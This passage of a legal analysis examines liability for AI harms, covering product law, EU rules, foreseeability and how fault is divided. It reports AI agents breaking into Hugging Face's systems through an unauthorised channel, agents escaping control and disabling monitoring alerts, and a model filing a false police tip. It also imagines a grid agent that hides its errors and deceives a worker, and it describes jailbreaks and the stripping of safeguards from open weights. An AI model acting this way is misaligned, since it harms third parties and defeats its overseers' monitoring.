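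All these tests assume that the AI system is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have usually treated the information in books as outside product law. Custom software looks more like a service, while an app sent to millions of identical phones looks more like a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the question for software in general.

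### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the chatbot app Character.AI in April 2023. He formed an intense attachment to a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

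In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. The central holding, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, is that the app is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. According to Moody's, the alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as an extension of earlier decisions about social media platforms, whose owners had also argued that they provided services rather than products.

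The distinction between the app and its ideas can be hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but if a chatbot encourages suicide, the harmful design may be its tendency to produce certain words. The distinction is easier to apply to an AI agent operating a power grid, because a command to open a circuit breaker does not express an idea to anyone.

The court also allowed the claims against Google, which had not sold the app. Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google and that the app could not have been built or run without Google's cloud services. The judge ruled that Garcia could sue Google as the maker of a component, based on allegations that included Google's contribution of intellectual property and AI technology to the design. Merely using technology similar to what Google had published would not have made Google a supplier. The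 same theory could let victims of the storm case sue the developer of the underlying model as well as the integrator. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was protected speech. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Garcia would still have had to prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that it caused the suicide, and that Google's involvement was as extensive as she alleged. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautions that such intermediate victories may give claimants false hope.

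Those questions never reached a jury. Ramakrishnan records that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with four related ones. The settlement also ruled out an appeal that might have produced a more authoritative answer. A federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind Florida's courts or those of other states. But other courts can still treat the ruling as persuasive, and later claimants can use it as a model for their pleadings.

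### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it on a device or uses it through the cloud. Its preamble expressly includes AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

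Under EU product liability law, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not defective because a health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. Courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot counts as information, like that column, or as the behaviour of defective software.

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, so both the integrator and the developer in the storm case could be liable. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, a fulfilment service provider that handles the product. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer, and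 extensive fine-tuning might be a substantial modification. The utility would usually not be liable on this basis if it only ran the agent as supplied.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant need not propose an alternative design. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning, and the preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. These rules are much more favourable to victims than the American Restatement.

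European Union law also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The claimant still has the burden of proof, but in certain situations the court must presume some elements of the claim unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

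| Situation | What the court presumes | Example from the storm case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds its test results |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm | Defect | The agent lacks the logging that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect | The agent disconnects homes that the grid could supply |
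| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | People fall ill in homes that the agent cut off |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Victims would have to explain the model's inner workings |

The last presumption may matter most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and under it claimants need not explain the system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. They must still show that the defect or causal link is "likely". If national courts read "likely" as more than 50%, the presumption would add little in countries whose ordinary standard of proof is similar. It would help claimants more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require much greater certainty.

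Manufacturers keep a development-risk defence, which lets them escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The relevant period can include any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can still update its model keeps control of it. If researchers discovered the defect a year after release, such a developer could not rely on what was known at release.

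How much the defence protects AI developers depends on how courts define the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the exact combination of weather data and instructions that made the agent fail. A claimant would reply that the defect was the agent's general tendency to act unreliably in unusual conditions, which researchers already knew about. The preamble's statement on unexpected behaviour favours the claimant, but it is not an operative rule. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of products if they can justify this in the public interest.

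Under European Union rules, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The rules exclude property used only for work. In the storm case, a family could claim for its burst pipes, but a factory could not. The rules also exclude pure economic loss, so they do not cover any of the $5bn, or part of the $3bn. National law cannot cap compensation for the losses that are covered. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Liability generally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

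### When and where the rules apply

The EU's new product liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive, which did not clearly include software, still covers older products. In *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Eversheds Sutherland therefore expects the two regimes to run side by side for some time. An AI system already in use on 9 December 2026 could come under the new rules if a later update or its continuous learning substantially modified it.

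Each member state must also write the rules into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, to disclose evidence, although a third party's refusal does not create a presumption of defect. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared, but its government said it would meet the deadline.

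Victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they depend on their member state to put it into national law. If a state did this late, its judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and some victims might have a claim only against the state. Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, but Jones Day already sees differences among the draft national laws.

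### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with harms outside product liability. It would have helped people who sued under national fault rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

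In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among the legislators. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and connects it with the EU's wider rethinking of whether it was regulating too much, after the United States turned towards deregulation. Supporters of withdrawal could also argue that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules, which already made evidence easier to obtain in many of the same cases.

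People whom the product rules exclude fare worst. They include a business that loses income during a blackout, a job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of her ethnicity, and a householder who wants to sue the utility for carelessly operating the agent. Each must rely on national or other EU law, usually without the extra disclosure rules and presumptions. The result may vary by country. French law imposes broad liability for fault, which can cover financial loss, while German law mainly protects listed interests such as life, health and property. A shop that lost trade in the storm case could therefore have a better claim in France than in Germany.

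The withdrawn proposal would not have removed that difference, because it created no new right to compensation and did not change which losses national law covers. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove for people who already had a claim. This could have decided cases brought by a deployer's victims, who may know nothing about how the system worked.

### Treating an AI agent like an employee

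Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a human operator at the utility carelessly disconnects a neighbourhood, the utility must pay for the mistake, provided it owes the residents a duty. If the utility replaces the operator with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, residents must prove that the utility itself was careless or that someone supplied a defective product. Automation could therefore reduce a company's liability without making anyone safer.

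Some scholars would close that gap by making companies answer for their AI agents as they do for employees. The usual reasons for vicarious liability apply well here, since the company decides what work to delegate, profits from it and can limit the agent's powers. The approach could also provide a remedy where victims would otherwise have none, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. An employer is liable when its salesman defrauds a customer in the course of his work, even though the loss is purely financial, so it could also be liable when its AI sales agent does the same.

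Existing law does not extend vicarious liability to AI systems, because that liability depends on the employee having committed a tort, and an AI system has no legal duties to breach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts can sometimes reach a similar result without comparing the AI system to an employee. The Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own website, so the wrong information came from the airline itself.

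A legislature could tell courts to treat the agent as if it were a person, but the courts would then need a standard for judging its conduct. An AI agent might cause half as many outages as human operators and still make some errors that no competent human would make. Each of those errors would look careless by a human standard, so the utility would have to pay even though it chose the safer system. If courts compared the agent with other AI systems instead, a failure common to all of them might count as reasonable. Fraud would also be hard to judge because it normally requires an intention to deceive, and experts disagree about whether models have intentions.

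It is also unclear who the employer would be. The utility gave the agent its task, the integrator set its standing instructions, and the developer shaped its behaviour through training. Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability for developers faces serious conceptual and moral difficulties, and prefers to extend the duty of care. The analogy is more convincing for deployers, since a company that assigns work to an agent is more like an employer than a company that trained the underlying model for thousands of uses. But a rule limited to deployers would leave the utility responsible for a flaw that only the developer could fix.

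## Foreseeability and intervening acts: how far responsibility reaches

A company whose carelessness caused a loss may still not have to pay for it. A careless act can have many consequences, and courts hold a defendant liable only for those closely enough connected to what made the act careless. American judges usually call this limit proximate cause, while the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* calls it scope of liability. In the storm case, the developer would argue that nobody could have expected the agent to silence alarms. If a hacker had manipulated the agent, the developer would also argue that the hacker alone should be liable for the result.

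### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Under section 29 of the Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In one of the Restatement's examples, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and injures her foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, but the gun's weight caused the injury, so the hunter is not liable for it.

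The general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it comes about does not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship carelessly leaked oil into Sydney harbour, and sparks from a wharf set it alight. The company in charge of the ship should have expected the oil to foul the wharf, but it was not liable for the fire because the trial judge had found that no reasonable person would have expected that oil to burn on water.

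Letting a grid agent silence alarms is careless because customers might lose power in the cold without anyone noticing. Hypothermia is an obvious result. Carbon monoxide poisoning in a family that runs a generator indoors is also within that risk, even if nobody at the developer thought about generators. But if a customer moves to a hotel for the night and a gas leak there injures her, the developer would not be liable. The outage is the reason she was in the hotel, but it did not make a gas leak more likely.

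A court can describe the same harm broadly or narrowly, and the choice may decide the case. Claimants prefer a broad description, such as "loss of power in winter", while defendants prefer a narrow one, such as "loss of power because an agent misread a sensor and then hid its mistake". There is no formula for deciding which is right, and judges largely leave the question to juries.

### When an agent breaks into another company's computers

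This rule is hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face because the agents' methods surprised the people who built them. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the ground that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also described it as unprecedented.

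Both descriptions can be true. The way the harm happened, with hundreds of agents coordinating through an unauthorised channel, may have been new. But the harm itself was unauthorised access to another company's computers, and developers isolate tests of hacking ability because the agents might otherwise attack real systems. Under the Restatement's test, the break-in therefore falls within the risk that made careful isolation necessary. Hugging Face would still have to prove that the isolation or monitoring was careless.

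Bonta also relies on OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They help prove foreseeability only if they happened before the attack and OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal in June, but nobody noticed until August, so this incident cannot show what the company actually knew in July. It may still support an argument that better monitoring would have warned OpenAI.

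Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable, at least from the time they identified it. It may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

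The same reasoning works less well for an ordinary office agent. If an agent asked to book a flight in 2023 had broken into the airline's computers, its developer could plausibly have said that nobody expected this. Courts judge foreseeability at the time of the defendant's conduct, so each publicised incident weakens that argument for later conduct. But a record of break-ins does not make every kind of misconduct foreseeable. In October 2026, officials in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. A developer that knew only about hacking incidents could still argue that false police reports were a different kind of harm.

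### When a later crime ends responsibility

Judges once thought that a deliberate crime nearly always ended the responsibility of a party whose earlier carelessness had made the harm possible. In a Kentucky case of 1910, a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street and a man lit a match. The court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Section 34 of the Restatement now applies its general risk test to later acts, so a crime ends the earlier party's responsibility only if it lies outside the risks that made that party's conduct careless.

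Lawsuits over two terrorist attacks in the United States show how differently the test can turn out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, victims on the ground sued the airlines for careless passenger screening and Boeing for weak cockpit doors. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims because, although nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a skyscraper before, screening exists to stop hijackers and it was foreseeable that a hijacked plane might crash. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser they believed the bombers had used, arguing that it could have sold a less explosive formula. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, treating the bombing as an intervening crime for which the manufacturer was not responsible.

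An AI developer may resemble either defendant, depending on what its model did. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal from it. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making the theft possible, just as few people would blame a good textbook. The developer looks more like an airline if its model wrote the attack for a user who had stated his purpose, because safeguards against misuse are meant to prevent that.

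### A user's crime

Claimants must also show that the company had a duty to act. This duty can arise if the company helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court recognised such a relationship between psychotherapists and their patients, so a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

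The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting test whether anything similar applies to a chatbot. Relatives of the victims, survivors, the government of British Columbia and the local school district have filed 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them. They argued that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that they had no duty to warn the police. They also said that the shooter's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

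Under the risk standard alone, if carelessly serving a user who discusses gun violence creates a risk of a shooting, the victims need not show that OpenAI could have foreseen which building the user would attack. But in duty-to-warn cases, the outcome can depend on whether there was an identifiable target. In 1980 the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a county for releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim to warn. The claimants could partly avoid this difficulty by arguing that ChatGPT made the violence more likely, so OpenAI helped create the danger rather than merely failing to report it. OpenAI also wants the case moved to British Columbia, where a court might apply different rules. The judge scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

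### Jailbreaks, stolen models and open weights

A user who jailbreaks a model gets it to ignore its safeguards, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. This seldom ends the developer's responsibility, because safeguards are meant to withstand such attempts. The dispute is then about whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer may have done enough if the attacker spent months finding a technique that every competent tester had missed, but probably not if a prompt that had circulated online for weeks still worked.

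If someone steals a model and causes harm with it, is the owner liable? Courts have faced the same question with vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left the key in her car, and a thief took it and injured a motorcyclist by driving carelessly. The California Supreme Court held that she was not liable. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held a contractor liable for leaving bulldozers unlocked overnight, after some young men started one and could not stop it. A runaway bulldozer is much more dangerous than a car, and it is easy to lock.

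The parameters, or weights, of a model that can write cyberweapons are more like the bulldozer. Even if their theft was foreseeable, it does not prove that the developer was careless. An intelligence service might defeat security that would have stopped everyone else, and a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be liable in negligence for what the thieves did next.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. A developer therefore cannot plausibly call such changes unforeseeable, and it cannot recall the published copies. Its best defence is that the release was reasonable despite the danger. Ramakrishnan notes that published weights let outside researchers study a model's safety and may reduce the market power of a few large companies. A jury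 could weigh these benefits against the risk, and its conclusion would depend heavily on what the model could do at release.

### The agent's own choice

An AI system may cause harm without anyone else intervening. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot predict or control, society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends this argument to AI agents, which neither their developers nor their users fully control.

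Negligence law does not require the developer to have predicted the particular command, so the argument sets too strict a test of foreseeability. The AI agent's choice also does not count as the later act of another person, because the law treats the agent as a thing. California's AB 316 still lets defendants argue about foreseeability, but those arguments should succeed only where the kind of harm was new.

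An agent might also act through people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a platform on which agents can hire humans to do physical tasks, and warns that these workers may not know they are taking part in a crime. Suppose the grid agent paid an electrician to disconnect a line and told him it was routine maintenance. His innocent act would not normally end anyone else's responsibility, because he did only what the agent had led him to do. If he realised the work would endanger people and went ahead anyway, his own wrongdoing would matter more, though the developer might still have had to guard against it.

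### Aiding a crime and failing to guard against it

AI companies facing claims over users' crimes may cite two recent Supreme Court decisions that favoured businesses. One is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under a federal statute that makes a person liable for aiding and abetting terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated Islamic State much as they treated everyone else.

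In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers over guns that traffickers had taken across the border to drug cartels. A 2005 federal statute blocks most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes that other people commit with their products, but it makes an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break gun-sales laws. Mexico relied on that exception, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by certain dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not made a plausible case, because it had alleged that the manufacturers were indifferent to illegal sales rather than that they helped bring them about. The Court did not decide whether the link between the sales and the violence in Mexico was close enough for liability.

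Neither decision sets the rule for negligence. Aiding a crime requires knowing about it and taking part in it, but a person can be negligent without knowing anything about the particular criminal. A developer that releases a model without basic safeguards has not joined in a later cyberattack, but it may have failed to take reasonable care against one. The gun statute indirectly supports this distinction, because Congress passed it to protect gun manufacturers from suits that cities and victims were bringing under ordinary tort law. AI developers have no equivalent protection.

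*Taamneh* could still influence negligence cases. The Court said the claimants had identified no duty requiring communication providers to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service illegally. OpenAI could use that reasoning against a claim that it should have done more about a flagged account. The reasoning would help less against a claim about text or code the model produced, because Twitter was accused only of carrying what others had written.

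### Developers' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

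The nonprofits accuse the companies of unlawful business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits want the court to treat as unlawful: building superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

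The California nonprofits are asking the court for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the defendant companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had when the lawsuit was filed. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems. Neither order would compensate anyone, and California's unfair-competition law does not let private claimants recover damages. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant in court.

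The suit faces obstacles that a victim's claim would not. Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. A judge would also have to decide whether a disaster that has not happened justifies stopping five companies' research. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers it consulted urged caution about suing before a disaster happens.

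A company's own warnings about a risk can matter more in a nuisance case than in many others. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was hazardous. If courts require the same knowledge of AI developers, executives' statements are an obvious source of evidence. Victims can also use a company's statements in an ordinary negligence suit to show that it knew about a risk.

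The companies can reasonably reply that the broadest quotations are too general to establish liability. A developer who believes AI may end the world cannot infer from this that a grid agent will disconnect homes in Ohio, or which precaution to take. A risk can also be foreseeable even though nobody was careless about it. If general alarm were enough, a developer would have foreseen every harm that any AI system ever caused, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

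More specific warnings are harder to dismiss. Bonta says OpenAI has warned for nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks, the same kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered. He also notes that OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If the storm case happened after that report, the developer in that case could hardly claim that nobody foresaw an agent silencing alarms. The claimant would need to prove only that a reasonable developer would have known about the problem, even if a different company wrote the report.

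Using warnings in this way may discourage companies from giving them, and gives companies another reason not to look for risks. If a company tests for a dangerous behaviour and publishes the result, future claimants can quote it against the company, but they would have no such document from a competitor that never ran the test.

A developer that stays silent about a danger can still be liable for it, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. For example, a company can be liable if it ignores a danger that its competitors have publicly described. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose serious risks to investors, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But none of this covers a danger that only one company could discover.

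The American rule for hospital safety reports is a possible compromise, much like the rule for air-accident reports. Since 2005, federal law has kept many of the reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations out of lawsuits, while patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI could stop claimants from quoting the safety reports a developer sends to an expert body, but still let them obtain the underlying logs and test results. Victims would still lose some of the clearest evidence of what the developer understood.

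### Financial loss without physical damage

Even foreseeable losses may fall outside negligence if they are purely financial. When a power line fails, shops predictably lose trade, but courts usually refuse to award them compensation. Such losses spread through suppliers, employees and customers with no clear limit, and a moment's carelessness could create liability far out of proportion to the fault.

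In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a steelworks recovered only some of its losses from a power cut. Contractors in Birmingham had carelessly cut the cable that supplied it. The steelworks had to remove molten metal from its furnace before it solidified, which reduced the metal's value by £368 and lost the company £400 in profit on that batch. The English Court of Appeal awarded both sums. It refused another £1,767 in lost profit on four batches that the steelworks could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not follow from damage to any property.

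Supporters of the rule add that businesses can insure against interruptions, and that the trade one firm loses often goes to another. If a restaurant closes for a night, its customers may eat next door. This argument is weaker for an AI failure that closes every restaurant in a city, because much of the lost trade then goes to no other business. The California Supreme Court nevertheless applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon displaced thousands of households. New Jersey's rule is less strict. In 1985 its highest court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced it to evacuate its terminal, because the airline belonged to a small group whose losses were particularly foreseeable.

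Software failures can cause huge financial losses with little physical damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4bn for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Many victims lost mainly time and money, because most of the computers worked again once technicians had removed the faulty file.

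Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500m and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Unlike its stranded passengers, Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike, which contends that the contract limits its liability to a few million dollars. Delta therefore alleged gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness that such limits often do not cover. It also alleged computer trespass, saying it had turned off automatic updates and CrowdStrike had installed this one without permission. In May 2025 the judge let both claims and part of a fraud claim proceed, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable. A small business that lost bookings because Delta's passengers never arrived could not have relied on either the contract or the trespass claim.

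Legislatures can change the rule for particular disasters. The Oil Pollution Act lets people such as fishermen recover earnings they lose because a spill damages natural resources, even if they own nothing the oil destroyed. No comparable American statute covers AI. In the storm case, a bakery whose pipes burst could claim for the repairs and for the trade it lost while making them, but the undamaged café next door could not claim for the trade it lost. In most states, the rule would limit the liable companies' payments to at most $3bn of the $8bn that the agent added.

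## Dividing responsibility among developer, integrator, deployer, user and victim

Suppose the victims in the storm case win $3bn for death, injury and property damage, and the jury finds all three companies careless. It assigns 50% of the fault to the utility for letting the agent suppress alarms, 30% to the integrator for building a product that could do so, and 20% to the developer for not passing on a warning sign from its own tests. The utility has $0.5bn in assets and insurance, and the integrator has $0.1bn. Only the developer can pay whatever the court orders. How much the victims receive depends on how the law treats the amount the other two can't pay.

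### When a company cannot pay its share

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The utility owes $1.5bn and pays $0.5bn, the integrator owes $0.9bn and pays $0.1bn, and the developer pays its full $0.6bn. The victims receive $1.2bn and do not recover the other $1.8bn.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole award from any of the three companies. They receive $3bn, of which the developer pays $2.4bn, four times its own share. The developer can then sue the other two for contribution, meaning the part of their shares that it has paid, but they have no money left. If every company could pay its share, both rules would lead to the same final division. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly when a liable company runs out of money, because it determines whether the victims or the other liable companies bear the loss.

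Supporters of joint and several liability argue that each company's carelessness helped cause the whole loss, and that an innocent victim should not suffer because one of the companies is bankrupt. Opponents reply that a rich company with 1% of the fault may have to pay nearly everything. Many American states have compromised by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. In Texas the share must generally exceed 50%, and in Pennsylvania it must be at least 60%.

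| Rule | Utility pays | Integrator pays | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% of fault | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn |
| Joint and several liability | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $2.4bn | $3.0bn |

The threshold does not help the victims here because no company's share exceeds 50%. Lowering it to include a share of exactly 50% would not help either, because only the utility has that share, and it has already paid all it has. A threshold can also make one percentage point of fault greatly change what the victims receive. If the jury assigned 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the utility and 20% to the integrator, the victims would receive $2.1bn. If it moved one point from the integrator to the developer, the developer would become jointly liable, and the victims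 would receive $3bn.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for measurable costs such as medical bills and repairs, but each owes only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. In 1997 a California appeals court held that this limit does not protect companies in the supply chain of a single defective product, so a product liability claim could leave the developer and the integrator jointly liable for both kinds of loss.

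### Careless victims and missing criminals

Victims can be at fault too. Suppose a family in the storm case runs a generator indoors, suffers $100,000 of harm from carbon monoxide, and bears 10% of the fault. Most American states apply comparative fault, which would reduce the family's award by 10%, to $90,000. Many of these states also bar a victim's claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold, either 50% or 51% depending on the state. Four states and the District of Columbia keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault that contributed to the harm normally bars the claim, so the family would receive nothing. Maryland's highest court upheld that rule in 2013, in the case of a young man whose face was crushed when he swung on an unanchored football goal.

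How much the family recovers also depends on whether the companies can pay. Suppose a bankrupt utility bears 70% of the fault, a solvent developer 20% and the family 10%. The family would receive $20,000 under several liability and $90,000 under joint and several liability. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law, would divide the utility's unpaid share between the developer and the family in proportion to their fault. Because the developer bears twice as much fault as the family, it would pay two thirds of the loss, about $67,000.

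A deliberate wrongdoer can bear most of the fault and pay none of the damages. If a hacker had manipulated the grid agent and the jury assigned him 80% of the fault, the companies might divide the remaining 20% in the same proportions as before. Under several liability, the victims would then receive only $0.52bn of their $3bn. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportionment would avoid this result by making a company jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share if the company is liable for failing to protect victims against a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing.

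A jury can assign more fault to a party that failed to prevent a crime than to the criminals. In 2005 a New York jury assigned 32% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the terrorists and 68% to the Port Authority, the public body that owned the buildings and had disregarded warnings about the car park. Because its share exceeded 50%, the Port Authority faced liability for all of the damages. In 2011 New York's highest court held that it was immune as a government body and therefore not liable.

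Many states with several liability also let jurors assign fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit. If the developer were abroad and the victims sued only the utility, the utility could blame the developer, and any share of fault the jury assigned to the developer would reduce what the utility owed.

### Who people think caused the harm

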